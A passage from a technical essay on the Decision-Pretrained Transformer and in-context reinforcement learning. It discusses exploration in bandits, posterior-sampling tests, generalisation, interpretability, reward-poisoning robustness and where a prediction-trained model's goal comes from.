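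The revealing arm never gives a reward above 0.10, so it is never the best action and never a label. The ideal predictor therefore gives it a probability of zero and each of the ten ordinary arms 0.1. After each failed pull, it divides the probability equally among the ordinary arms not yet tried. The good arm is equally likely to be tried anywhere from first to tenth, so following these predictions wastes 4.5 pulls on average, each losing 1 in reward. Pulling the revealing arm first would lose 0.945 on average and nothing after that.

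Training discourages the better strategy. If a model moved 10% of its probability to the revealing arm, its penalty would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, whatever the label. The ideal predictor therefore never pulls that arm, though it can make full use of the arm's result if the result is already in the context. Contexts from random play include pulls of the revealing arm, and the model learns from the labels what the results imply. If the context shows that the revealing arm gave a reward of 0.07, the ideal predictor puts all its probability on arm 7.

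Russo and Van Roy give similar examples, with a slightly different formula for the revealing arm. They point out that Thompson sampling and UCB never pull it either, because both methods only try actions that might be optimal. As ordinary arms are added, the regret of both methods grows in proportion to the number of arms. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the method suits problems where the best way to find the optimal action is to test the most promising ones. Lee and colleagues' five-armed bandits are such problems, so the DPT's good results there can't show whether it seeks information.

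Russo and Van Roy designed an alternative called information-directed sampling, which does put a value on information. At each step, it chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest ratio of

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is optimal).

In the example, pulling an ordinary arm first has an expected regret of 0.9 and yields 0.47 bits of expected information, so the ratio of squared regret to information is about 1.7. Pulling the revealing arm has a slightly higher expected regret, 0.945, but yields 3.32 bits, so its ratio is about 0.27. Information-directed sampling therefore pulls the revealing arm first, then plays the good arm from the second round on. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) also reports that this method often beats Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically.

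The ideal predictor passes up the revealing arm, which has a slightly lower expected reward than an ordinary first pull. Another of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows that it also passes up information when gathering it wouldn't reduce the expected reward. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients works. The player can use a single ingredient or an equal mixture of several, and the reward is the working ingredient's share of the mixture. A single ingredient has a 1 in 1,024 chance of yielding a reward of 1, while a mixture of half the ingredients has a 1 in 2 chance of yielding 1/512. The expected reward is the same, but the mixture rules out half of the candidates whether or not it contains the working ingredient. By halving the candidates each time, a player finds the working ingredient in ten rounds.

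The optimal action is always to use the working ingredient alone, so the training labels never include a mixture. The ideal predictor therefore tries the ingredients one at a time, failing about 511 times on average, and misses information it could get from mixtures with no downside.

The ideal predictor can ignore reward in the same way. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0, or the reverse, with equal probability, while arm C always gives 0.9. For a single choice with no earlier record, C has the highest expected reward, since A and B each average 0.5. But the best arm is always either A or B, so the ideal predictor never chooses C. It selects actions by their probability of being the correct label, which often, but not always, goes along with high reward.

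### Could different training supply what is missing?

Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, trained a variant of the DPT with an added incentive to explore. They trained a second network alongside it to predict each arm's average reward, and the variant's training objective included a bonus for putting probability on arms where those predictions were far off. In their bandit tests, the variant's regret rose less steeply than the DPT's as rewards became noisier, although the advantage faded at the highest noise levels.

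However, their bonus would not solve the eleven-armed problem. Before any pulls, the best guess for an ordinary arm's reward is 0.1, and the squared error of that guess averages 0.09. The revealing arm's reward is always between 0.01 and 0.10, so the squared error of the best guess for it averages about 0.0008. The bonus favours arms whose own rewards are hard to predict, but the revealing arm is valuable because its reward gives information about the other arms.

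*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) did train transformers to use an arm like this. One network learned to predict the best arm from a record, with a penalty like the DPT's. A second network chose which arms to pull, and reinforcement learning trained it to make the first network confident in few pulls. On bandits with a "magic" arm whose reward encodes which arm is best, the system needed close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls. Although the system learned to interpret the magic arm through prediction, its tendency to pull that arm came from reward.

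A simpler defense of prediction is to change the labels. Lin and colleagues prove that, with enough suitable data, supervised pretraining produces a model that imitates the source of its labels, averaged over any information the source had that is missing from the record. If the source has full information about the task and supplies the optimal action, this average is Thompson sampling, whereas if the source is an algorithm that uses only the record, the model reproduces that algorithm. Labels from information-directed sampling would therefore teach a transformer to pull the revealing arm first, using a prediction objective and no reward in training.

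The reply shows that a prediction objective is compatible with information-seeking behaviour, but relying on it means abandoning most of claim 3, which covers actions that the model was never given as targets. With the new labels, pulling the revealing arm is a target, so a model that pulls it may only be imitating a policy that someone designed to seek information, much as Duan and colleagues' network copied the Gittins index. That would support claim 1, since the model would earn high reward after training by prediction alone. To support claim 3, the model would have to pull a revealing arm in a kind of task where the labels had never included one.

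## Do trained models match the theory, and does the behaviour generalise?

The posterior-sampling theorem describes an ideal predictor, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a small network on a finite set of examples. The network's low regret shows that it chose well, but not that it sampled from a posterior, since UCB also has low regret and doesn't sample from one. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the network's probabilities directly.

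### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

Under their definition, a network qualifies if its action probabilities match those of posterior sampling for some prior over tasks, even if that prior differs from the distribution of training tasks. Chen and colleagues prove that any network that meets this definition must satisfy two conditions.

One property of a posterior sampler is sufficient-statistic invariance: its choice probabilities depend on the data only through a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. In a bandit whose rewards have normally distributed noise of known size, each arm's number of pulls and total reward are a sufficient statistic. Suppose arm 1 gave rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 in one record and 0.6 three times in another, and the records are otherwise identical. The total is 1.8 in both, so a posterior sampler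 gives the same probabilities for each record. The order of the pulls makes no difference either.

The other condition is the martingale property, which rules out predictable drift. If a posterior sampler predicts the results of further pulls from its current beliefs, its current probability for an arm equals the average of the probabilities it would give after those pulls. In the earlier two-armed example, one rewarded pull of arm A raised its probability to 0.8. The chance that another pull of A gives a reward is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reward would raise the probability to 0.94, and no reward would lower it to 0.5. The average, 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again 0.8.

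To test invariance, Chen and colleagues drew 5,000 new bandits, collected a record from each, and changed the record in ways that kept every arm's number of pulls and total reward. The "sort" change put the pulls in ascending order of reward. The "replace" change replaced each of an arm's rewards with the arm's average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the total the same. They checked whether the network's probability for each arm changed on average. This is more lenient than requiring equal probabilities in every pair of records, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. They sorted the pulls instead of shuffling them because random shuffling would have made the differences cancel automatically.

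The DPT failed all 56 tests, which covered Gaussian, Bernoulli (0-or-1 reward) and linear bandits, several record lengths, and records collected by other programs and by the DPT itself. The largest p-value was about 0.0002, meaning that a network with no average difference would produce a gap at least that large about once in 5,000 tries. Most were far smaller.

The martingale test needs a model that can predict rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal arm and the reward from it. GDPT learns to predict the next arm and reward in records of Thompson sampling, which makes it closer to Algorithm Distillation. Each variant generated 5,000 continuations of a fixed record, and the researchers compared its average probabilities afterwards with those at the start. DPT′ failed every time. GDPT passed in only two of 80 settings, both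 Bernoulli bandits. Both variants also failed every sort and replace test.

The martingale result for DPT′ is hard to interpret because even a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail the test. Its reward targets come only from optimal arms, so the rewards it generates can be too high. In the earlier bandit, one arm pays half the time and the other pays either three quarters or one quarter of the time. The uncertain arm starts with a 0.5 probability of being better. If DPT′ picks that arm and generates its reward as if it were optimal, the arm pays three quarters of the time, although the true chance is one half. Averaged over which arm DPT′ picks, the probability that the uncertain arm is better rises from 0.5 to 0.56 in one step. The targets for GDPT are rewards that Thompson sampling received, so GDPT's failures are better evidence.

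Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to order was the main problem. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ without position markers and had them average over the whole record, so the order of the pulls could not affect the output. Sorting therefore made no difference. But on Gaussian bandits, both networks still failed every replace test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

### How a network can fail the tests and still play well

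On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, but its action probabilities were measurably different. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching Thompson sampling's performance isn't enough to show that a model is a posterior sampler.

This is possible partly because many errors in the probabilities reduce the reward only slightly. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.80 and 0.79. Thompson sampling might choose them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while a network chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The distributions are far apart, but the expected loss per pull is only 0.004 for Thompson sampling and 0.001 for the network.

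The altered records are also unusual, since ordinary play almost never produces fifty pulls in ascending order of reward. The noise in the replace test is uniform between −1 and 1 before adjustment, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 in training. A sampler that treats the noise level as known would ignore the extra scatter, but one that treats it as uncertain could reasonably respond to it. Failing the replace test could therefore reflect a different assumption about noise, though this explanation doesn't apply to the sort test.

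The tests also don't measure the size of the discrepancy. With 5,000 bandits, a small but consistent difference is enough to produce a tiny p-value. But Chen and colleagues also found a gap between the DPT and Thompson sampling in ordinary play, so unfamiliar records can't fully explain the discrepancy.

*Vintix II* trained a much larger descendant of the DPT and reports more favourable evidence. It held the current observation fixed, gave the model records from a demonstrator ranging from empty to 500 steps, and sampled 100 actions at each length. The actions varied widely when the record was short and clustered together when it was long, which the paper describes as consistent with posterior sampling.

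A model that becomes more certain as data accumulate is consistent with the theory, but this is weak evidence because almost any sensible learner does the same, including one that updates too quickly or too slowly. A model that only copied the demonstrator would also settle on the demonstrator's actions given more examples of them. The tests by Chen and colleagues are more demanding because they check how much the probabilities change and what makes them change.

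A trained model can depart from Thompson sampling and still perform well. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on four kinds of problem, including 20-armed bandits and pricing, and compared them with standard algorithms over 100 rounds. The transformers had lower regret on all four. The researchers attribute this partly to what the transformers learned about the training distribution and partly to greedier choices, which help when few rounds remain to use what exploration reveals.

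The DPT can avoid getting stuck without matching a posterior exactly, as long as it leaves some probability on arms that the record hasn't ruled out. The failed tests therefore matter less to the explanation of its exploration than they might seem to.

### When the model's own choices make the record

When the model is used online, each choice it makes becomes part of its next input. A small error can therefore lead to a record unlike those in training, and the model's next error may then be larger.

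The bound that Lin and colleagues proved covers this risk. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the class of networks includes one that matches the ideal predictor, the trained network's loss relative to that predictor over T rounds is at most about

C × T² × √R × √(L/n),

where n is the number of training records, C is a constant and L depends mainly on how varied the available networks are. R measures the mismatch between the ideal predictor's play and the training contexts. To compute it, take the ideal predictor's probability for each arm it pulls, divide by the probability that the context program would have pulled that arm, and multiply these ratios over all rounds. R is the average of this product over the ideal predictor's play.

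In the earlier example with random pulls of five arms, R was nearly ten million after ten rounds. Because the bound depends on R/n, the same guarantee would require that many times more training records than with contexts from the ideal predictor. Wang and colleagues point out that R can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, which makes the bound vacuous. A player can lose at most 2T in reward over T rounds, so a bound in the millions for ten rounds adds no information.

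The bound allows for the worst case, and trained networks evidently do better. One likely reason is that a network that learns to use counts and averages can handle many records it has never seen. The contexts in Lee and colleagues' basic bandit also gave extra weight to one randomly chosen arm, so training included records dominated by a single arm, much like those of a player who has settled on one arm.

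Lin and colleagues note that a good context algorithm may reduce the mismatch, R, and so the number of records needed. If the same algorithm also supplies the labels, as in Algorithm Distillation, R is 1, but the network can only learn to imitate that algorithm.

Wang and colleagues instead kept the optimal labels and changed the contexts during training. In one experiment, they trained a transformer for 50 rounds on contexts from a fixed program. For the next 80 rounds, two thirds of the contexts were new ones in which the current transformer had chosen the actions, and the rest came from the fixed program. This worked better than using the fixed program's contexts for all 130 rounds. Because the transformer's choices changed as it trained, the researchers generated new contexts in every round.

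When predictions influence later data, training can in principle fail to converge, because each update to the network changes the data it learns from. Wang and colleagues did not see this happen, and they argue that it won't if the network is flexible enough. The network's predictions affect which records it trains on, but they don't change the best prediction for any given record.

The drawback is a less clean test of prediction, because the model's outputs affect which inputs it trains on. They don't affect the labels, though, and the algorithm generates each batch of contexts before using it to update the weights, so the update gives the model no direct credit for steering towards records that are easier to predict.

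### Noisier rewards

A change in the task can make a DPT perform worse even if the model's own play does not. The DPT learns how noisy rewards are from its training tasks, and it is not told when the noise level changes. Suppose the rewards in training had a standard deviation of 0.3, and after ten pulls each, one arm's average is 0.3 above another's. At that noise level, the gap is about 2.2 standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence that the first arm is better. If the noise is now 0.95, the same gap is only about 0.7 standard deviations and could easily be luck. A model that still acts as if the noise were 0.3 will commit to an arm too early.

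Yang and Chen found that the DPT's regret rose as they raised the variance of test rewards. They highlight variances from 0.3 to 0.9, which are standard deviations of about 0.55 to 0.95. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' earlier report of good performance at standard deviations up to 0.5. Some increase in regret was also inevitable, because noisier rewards make the problem harder for any algorithm.

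Yang and Chen trained on two datasets, one with plenty of exploration and one with long records biased towards an expert's choices. The DPT was less robust with the expert-biased data, and their curiosity bonus helped more there. In the extreme case, where the recorded player always pulls the best arm, the network can reduce its penalty by naming the arm in the record, without learning anything from the rewards. Such contexts also violate the theorem's compliance condition.

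### Hundreds of tasks

*Vintix II*, published in April 2026, tests scale with a model of 928 million weights. The 209 training tasks and 46 test tasks come from the same ten domains, which include robot control, driving, and heating and ventilation.

Actions in these tasks are continuous quantities, such as forces on a robot's joints, so the model can't assign a probability to each one. Instead, it transforms random noise step by step into an action. The output is a random draw from a learned distribution, which avoids the problem in the earlier pricing example, where the model output a single average.

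The researchers scored the model on a scale where random play gets 0% and the demonstrator gets 100%. On unseen tasks, they first gave the model up to 2,500 steps of demonstrator play as a prompt. The model scored 102% in the driving domain, 100% in a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains involving energy use in buildings.

They then repeated the test from a cold start, with no record. The results were about as good in eight of the ten domains. The prompted model did better in the other two, both robot manipulation benchmarks, one of which involved two-handed tasks. The paper concludes that models of this kind are strong at exploitation but still limited in exploration at test time.

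Equal scores in the other eight domains don't necessarily mean that the model explored well, because on training tasks in four domains it played almost as well as the demonstrator from its first episode and had little left to discover. Robot tasks with new goal positions give better evidence, although the tasks were in the training set. Without any example episodes, the model scored 85% on them, 3% better than REGENT, an earlier model that had received 100 expert episodes.

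The training data also differ from those in the posterior-sampling theorem. The contexts came from demonstrators already trained on each task, with varying amounts of random noise added to their actions. These actions reflected knowledge of the task that wasn't in the record, so the contexts weren't compliant. A model trained this way can rely partly on the demonstrator's actions as hints about the task. Those hints are absent at a cold start, which may account for some of the shortfall on the harder robot tasks.

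Still, Lee and colleagues' training method works far beyond five-armed bandits and the Dark Room task, which strengthens the case for claim 1, that a model trained only by prediction can earn high reward in new tasks. However, the new tasks had to come from familiar domains. The model has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same format, so it can't yet handle tasks with a new observation or action format.

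### Unfamiliar partners

The weakest results come from cooperative tasks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the DPT and Algorithm Distillation in a game where two players prepare and deliver meals. Each player sees only part of the kitchen, and players lose points for wrong deliveries. The partner's policy stays fixed, so in principle the model can treat the partner as an unknown part of the task and infer its habits from the record.

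The researchers trained the models with partners produced by reinforcement learning and tested them with partners that followed hand-written rules. Across six familiar kitchens, the DPT and random play both had an average return of 7.4, while Algorithm Distillation had 8.1. In two new kitchens, the DPT averaged 6.9 and random play averaged 8.0.

Much of that reward came from the partners. With the most self-sufficient type of partner, the DPT earned 40 in four of the familiar kitchens, but random play earned between 35 and 40 there. With the least self-sufficient type, the DPT earned nothing in the same four kitchens, and in one of the wider kitchens it scored −23.4, compared with 0 for random play.

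The returns also did not improve from episode to episode, so the models showed little sign of in-context reinforcement learning. Giving the models longer contexts or information about the partner's actions did not reliably help, and larger networks helped only modestly. In one kitchen the DPT averaged 9.1, compared with 0.2 for random play, so it had learned some useful behaviour in training but did not adapt it to the partner.

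The posterior-sampling theorem doesn't guarantee success here, because it applies to tasks from the training distribution and these partners behaved quite differently from those in training. But Jing and colleagues report that the failures persisted in further checks that included unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning, so the switch to hand-written rules is probably not the only cause.

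The failure does not seem to be specific to prediction. The researchers also trained a model on the same data to explicitly maximise reward, and it averaged 8.3 in the familiar kitchens and 3.4 in the new ones, with no clear improvement within a run. The benchmark still limits how far claim 1 generalises.

### What the network computes

Regret and action probabilities don't show how a network reaches its decisions. Some research on this question examines what trained transformers actually do. Other research proves only that a transformer could carry out a given algorithm, and these proofs are easy to mistake for evidence about trained networks.

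Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate Thompson sampling on linear bandits. They build the algorithm out of operations that transformer layers can perform, including an approximation to the matrix square root that Thompson sampling uses to draw from its posterior. The proof doesn't show that training finds those weights. The number of layers in the construction grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but Lee and colleagues' bandit network had four layers, so it may well have used some other method.

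Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, paired a proof of this kind with a training experiment. They studied SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. After each step, it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state and action. Liang and Lai constructed weights that make a single simplified transformer layer perform this update exactly, then trained such a layer on 5,000 random tasks to see what weights it would learn.

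After training, the relevant weights matched the construction, apart from an arbitrary scaling factor. On 100 new tasks, the trained layer's updates produced almost the same returns as SARSA. Liang and Lai also prove that training converges to the constructed solution if it starts close enough, but they don't prove this for an arbitrary starting point.

This is evidence about trained weights, but the layer was trained differently from a DPT. It received SARSA's current estimates as input and learned to output SARSA's updated estimates, so it was explicitly taught the algorithm it reproduced. A DPT's only target is the best action, and it has to find its own way of inferring that action. Liang and Lai's results therefore make it more plausible that transformers can learn reinforcement learning algorithms, but they don't show that a DPT learns SARSA or anything like it.

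The closest look at a DPT-style network is Fang and Rajan's *From Memories to Maps* (2025). They trained a three-layer transformer to predict optimal actions in 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes. They represented each location as a list of ten numbers and tested the network in environments whose lists it had never seen. It therefore couldn't rely on remembering what a location looked like, and had to work out from the record how the locations fitted together.

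In the grids, the network came close to the maximum return after a record that included the reward only once. When the record showed a roundabout route to the goal, the network chose a shorter one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. In the mazes, it could return to the reward from places that the recorded player had visited only after leaving it. Q-learning, a standard method that passes value backwards along recorded steps, did worse from those places because the record contained no path from them to the reward. Fang and Rajan suggest that the network had learned how to reverse a move.

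Fang and Rajan then examined the network's internal activity. They found that, while reading the record, the network stored the results of intermediate calculations alongside its representations of the recorded steps. When it had to act, it retrieved those results instead of working everything out from the raw record. This strategy differs from standard model-free methods, which store an estimate of how good each action is and improve it gradually from experience, and from standard model-based methods, which learn a map of the environment and use it to plan ahead. The network also developed similar internal representations for environments that had the same layout but looked different.

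So at least one network trained on optimal actions organised the record into a form that helped it reach goals, rather than only matching its current situation to a remembered example. It is uncertain how far this carries over to the original DPT, because Fang and Rajan placed the record before the query state, whereas Lee and colleagues placed it after. A network that reads the record first must process it without the query state, which could encourage it to store results that are useful for many queries. Lee and colleagues' network already has the query state when it reads the record, so it could use a more direct method.

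Fang and Rajan's network also worked only from fixed records, so their analysis concerns how a network uses information it already has about a goal. None of these three studies traces how a trained DPT computes the spread of probabilities over untried arms that leads it to explore.

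## Where does the model's goal come from?

In a new bandit, the DPT usually ends up pulling the arm with the highest average reward. Four parts of Lee and colleagues' set-up together produce this behaviour. The labels come from someone who has already solved the task, the model has to infer the task, the context records rewards, and a program carries out the predicted actions and adds the results to the context.

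### Removing one part at a time

Without informed labels, the model does not learn to favour one arm over another. Suppose each training example keeps its record of pulls and rewards, but the label is an arm drawn at random. The best prediction is a probability of 0.2 for each of the five arms, whatever the record contains, so the trained model plays at random. If the label is the recorded player's own action, the model learns to imitate that player. Dong and colleagues trained a network this way on Dark Room records with an average reward below 30% of the optimum, and it did poorly in new rooms.

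Without a hidden task, the model would not need the record. If arm 3 were best in every training bandit, the model could reduce its penalty to zero by always predicting arm 3, and it would keep pulling arm 3 in a new bandit where arm 5 was best. The labels must also contain information that is not in the record. If they came from Thompson sampling or UCB instead, an option that Wang and colleagues mention, the model would explore only because it was copying an algorithm that explores.

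Without rewards, a record of random pulls contains no information about which arm is best. The model would keep giving each arm a probability of 0.2, and its regret would match that of random play, about 167 over 500 pulls. In tasks with states, the model could still learn something without rewards. Fang and Rajan compared how their network represented locations with the rewards in the context and with all of them set to zero. With rewards, the network sometimes placed the rewarded location farther from the others. This suggests that the network learns the layout from the recorded moves and the goal from the rewards, though the comparison rests on plots from a few environments.

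Recorded actions can partly replace rewards as evidence of which arm is best if the recorded player favoured good arms. When Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model on records with extra pulls of the best arm, it behaved like the cautious lower confidence bound (LCB) method.

The network only turns a record into five probabilities, and a program has to act on them to pull an arm. If the program never added the results to the record, the model would choose based on an empty record every time. If the program always carried out the least probable action, the system would avoid the arm most likely to be best, even with the same network.

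### Imitating an informed labeller

Only the labelling step in this procedure compares actions by how much reward they bring. The main objection to treating reward as the model's goal is therefore that the labeller did the optimising, and the model only estimates what the labeller would answer.

Lin and colleagues give a formula that makes the objection precise. Let L(a | D, τ) be the labeller's probability of naming action a, where D is the complete record and τ is the task. The labeller may see both, but the model sees only the current state s and the record so far, Dₜ. The ideal model's probability for a is

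M(a | s, Dₜ) = E[L(a | D, τ) | s, Dₜ],

where E is the average over all the tasks and complete records that remain possible, weighted by their probability.

The DPT's labeller uses τ, but Lin and colleagues also describe an "approximate DPT", whose labeller sees only the complete record. This labeller might name the arm with the highest average after 500 pulls. A model that has seen only ten pulls must then predict which arm the labeller will name after all 500. The label can depend on who collected the record, because if the player rarely tries arm 5, the labeller has little chance of discovering that it is best.

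The formula has no term for reward. Reward can affect the model's output as evidence in the record or through the rule the labeller followed. If the labeller had followed a different rule, the model would follow that rule instead.

### Labels that name the worst action

Suppose the experimenters keep the same bandits, records, penalty and program, but label each example with the worst arm instead of the best.

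In the earlier two-armed bandit, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. With an empty record, the ideal predictor still gives each arm a probability of 0.5. If the program pulls A and gets a reward, the probability of being the worst arm falls to 0.2 for A and rises to 0.8 for B, so the program will probably switch to B. If B then gives no reward, the model's probability for B rises to 0.94, which makes the program more likely to stay with B.

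The same happens in the five-armed bandit. The arms' averages are uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is symmetric, so finding the worst arm is the same problem as finding the best one with every reward r replaced by 1 − r, and a network should learn either equally easily. On average, the worst of five arms has a mean reward of 1/6 and the best has 5/6, so always pulling the worst arm gives a regret of about 333 over 500 pulls. The inverted model would need to use the rewards it receives to find the worst arm. Even with some pulls spent searching, its regret would be over 300, far worse than random play.

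The labeller could instead name the arm whose average reward is closest to 0.5. A model trained on those labels would explore until it found an arm that averages about 0.5 and then stay with it. So the recorded rewards are evidence about which task the model is in, and the labels determine what it does with that evidence.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) tested a milder change to the labels, replacing a random 30% of the best-arm labels with the second-best arm in one stage of training. Regret in ordinary five-armed bandits rose from 13.0 to 25.9. A model that matched these labels exactly would pull the second-best arm 30% of the time even after identifying the best one. The two arms' mean rewards differ by 1/6 on average, so this would add about 25 to its regret over 500 pulls. The actual increase was about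 half that, perhaps because the altered labels came after ordinary pretraining. Still, the model shifted toward its labels even though this lowered its reward.

The inverted-label argument is about where the model's direction comes from. It doesn't show that the model has no goal, because the inverted model would search for the worst arm and settle on it. Whether such behaviour is enough for agency is a separate question.

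### Falsified rewards

If the rewards in the context are evidence, false rewards should mislead the model, and training should be able to change how it interprets them. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested both predictions. They used the same kind of five-armed bandit as Lee and colleagues and added an attacker that could change the recorded reward on 40% of pulls. The attacker shifted each arm's reward by a fixed amount, within a budget, and used reinforcement learning to find the shifts that most reduced the player's true reward. For instance, subtracting 3 from the best arm's reward on 40% of pulls would lower its recorded average by 1.2, more than the largest possible difference between two arms' true averages.

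The DPT's true regret rose from 11.5 without an attack to 59.4 with one. This increase alone doesn't count against the idea that the model seeks reward, because any player who sees only false results will be misled. Thompson sampling's regret rose even more, from 8.7 to 94.3, under an attacker trained against it.

The researchers then trained the DPT further on falsified records, with the true best arm as the label, while the attackers kept adapting. Regret under the attack aimed at the original DPT fell to 24.8, but regret without an attack rose slightly to 13.0. This is the closest real experiment to the inverted labels. In many of the falsified records, the correct label was an arm with poor recorded rewards, and the model learned to follow the label rather than the rewards.

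In linear bandits, the retrained model did better under attack, with a regret of 1.4 when the attacker falsified 20% of the rewards and 3.9 when all the rewards were true. This is possibly because the attackers concentrated on the best arms, so a suspiciously low reward helped identify the best arm. Sasnauskas and colleagues compare the retrained model to posterior sampling with beliefs that allow for falsified rewards.

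This skill was fairly specific to the kind of attack used in training. Against an attacker that adjusted its shifts during play, a model retrained only on fixed shifts had a regret of 88.1, compared with 37.1 for one retrained against such attackers.

In one example, a 5-by-5 version of Dark Room had two goals, worth 1 and 2, and the labels led to the goal worth 2. Partway through the further training, an attacker added 1 to that goal's reward, so the model received a reward of 3, which had never occurred in pretraining. The model settled on a low-reward square, whereas a player that simply preferred larger rewards would have stayed at the goal. After another round of training, the model ignored the false reward.

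This fits the view that the model had learned what particular rewards imply about the correct label, rather than to seek more reward. But the evidence is a single illustrated run, and a network trained on reward can also behave strangely when given an unfamiliar input.

### Weaker supervision

The objection would be much weaker if a DPT could learn to earn reward without a labeller who knew the right actions. Several studies have reduced the supervision, but information about good actions still enters somewhere. One way to find where is to look for the step someone would have to reverse to get a model that avoids reward.

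Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal labels in Dark Room with labels from PPO, the reinforcement learning method used earlier as a comparison. They trained a separate PPO policy for 1,000 episodes in each of the 80 training rooms, then took the labels from these policies and the contexts from the episodes they had played. The resulting model performed on par with the original DPT. A model trained with PPO labels and random contexts was only slightly worse in some settings.

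Nobody has to know the optimal action in advance, and the labeller can be slow because it finishes before the transformer is trained. But the model's goal still depends on the labeller's objective. PPO maximised reward in all 80 rooms, and if it had been set to minimise reward, the finished model would seek low reward instead. The same dependence remains at a larger scale in *Vintix II*, which relabelled about 710 million recorded steps with the actions of demonstrators already trained on the 209 tasks.

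Chen and Paternain (2024) used no trained policies in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*. To label a square, their method tries each possible action there, follows each with a fixed number of random moves, and keeps the action that led to the most reward. This works in a room with one goal because a random walker that starts a step closer to the goal tends to reach it sooner. In online tests, their model beat the best earlier method by 135% on average.

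Here, optimising means picking the highest of a few totals, and picking the lowest would reverse the model's goal. The labeller can also restart the task from any square and compare every action. Chen and Paternain limit the method to bandits and grid worlds with a single goal. If the goal were next to a pit, a random walker nearby would often fall in, so the labels could point away from the goal.

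Dong and colleagues used existing records of mediocre play and ran no new trials. Their network learns to predict the recorded actions, with each action weighted by exp(A/η). A, the action's advantage, is how much more later reward it brings than the recorded player's average from the same state, and η is a constant, set to 1. Suppose a player chose two actions equally often, one with an advantage of 1 and the other with an advantage of −1. Their weights are 2.72 and 0.37, so the best prediction changes from 0.5 each to 0.88 and 0.12. Two other transformers estimate the advantages from the recorded rewards.

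On linear bandits with 20 arms, this model had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling and only slightly higher regret than the DPT. The records came from randomly generated players, so the weights supplied most of the information about good arms. Changing the sign of A would reverse the model's preference among arms. In Dark Room and Miniworld, the records also supplied information, because the recorded player took the optimal action at some randomly chosen steps. Dong and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a model could infer near-optimal actions from random records alone. This is compatible with Chen and Paternain's success, since their labeller could run new trials wherever needed.

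The weighting also brings reward into the training objective, which now favours actions that were followed by more reward. Dong and colleagues show that fitting the weighted actions amounts to searching for a policy that has a high average advantage and stays close to the recorded behaviour. The training is still supervised, and the network's outputs still have no consequences during training.

*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) combines a DPT-style transformer with Q-learning and a learned model of the environment. In three simulated control tasks, performance fell when the researchers removed Q-learning, and fell furthest when they removed both additions, which left the original DPT. The paper describes what remained as behavioural cloning, or plain imitation, that fails to generalise in complex tasks. Losing the environment model accounts for part of the largest drop, but the result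 fits the objection that if the actions in the data are mediocre, something other than prediction has to pick out the better ones.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, published in February 2026, replaces rewards with preferences. In one version, the context shows two actions at each state and which is preferred, but the labels are still optimal actions. This version generalised well to new tasks, so the evidence in the context doesn't have to be a reward.

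Another version also drops the labels and trains the network to give preferred actions more probability than rejected ones. It performed about as well as the version with optimal labels, and in a robot-arm task it did better than the DPT. However, the preferences came from a program that favoured the action with the higher optimal advantage, meaning the one that would lead to more reward if play were perfect from then on. Calculating this requires a solution to the task. Under the standard formula for such preferences, an action whose advantage is 2 higher than its rival's wins 88% of comparisons. The network receives no rewards or optimal labels, but each comparison contains some information about the optimal policy, and swapping the winners and losers would train the network to favour worse actions.

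In a third version, the program compares whole runs of play and ranks those with higher total reward above the others. This requires a measure of success but not a solved task. The paper suggests that language models that are told the task's goal could make the comparisons instead, and includes a small test of this. The information about good behaviour would then come from the language model's judgement and from whoever wrote down the goal.

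Weaker supervision therefore changes who or what does the optimising, and how much of it happens before training. Each of these methods still has a step that ranks actions or runs by how good they are. This supports the objection, but such a step seems unavoidable, because a model could not learn to prefer good actions if nothing in its training data distinguished them from bad ones.

### Do other goals also come from outside?

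Defenders of the DPT can reply that every goal comes from outside in this sense. RL², the recurrent network trained on reward, pursues reward because its designers wrote a reward function and an algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the network's reward. If they had reversed the sign of the reward, training would have produced a network that avoids what RL² pursues. Evolution gives animals goals in a similar way, yet few people conclude that an animal isn't really seeking sugar. Many animals like sweet food because ancestors that ate it left more offspring, and if sweet food had been poisonous, selection would have favoured animals that disliked it.

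This reply defeats the simplest form of the objection. If a goal that came from outside a system couldn't be the system's own, neither RL² nor an animal would have goals of its own. The inverted-label argument doesn't distinguish the DPT from them either, since the process that produced each of the three has a step that someone could reverse.

The parallel is weaker in what the outside source provides. Evolution and reinforcement learning respond to the results of what a creature or network does. They supply no correct actions, so the system must find good behaviour through its own attempts. The DPT receives the correct action for each training example, which the labeller has already found. Even so, the DPT does more than copy behaviour, because no labeller showed it how to act before the record reveals the correct action.

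In the earlier eleven-armed bandit, training on reward over the whole run, as in RL², would favour pulling the revealing arm first. The DPT's training discourages that pull because it teaches the model to agree with an informed labeller. In five-armed bandits, both kinds of training lead to much the same play.

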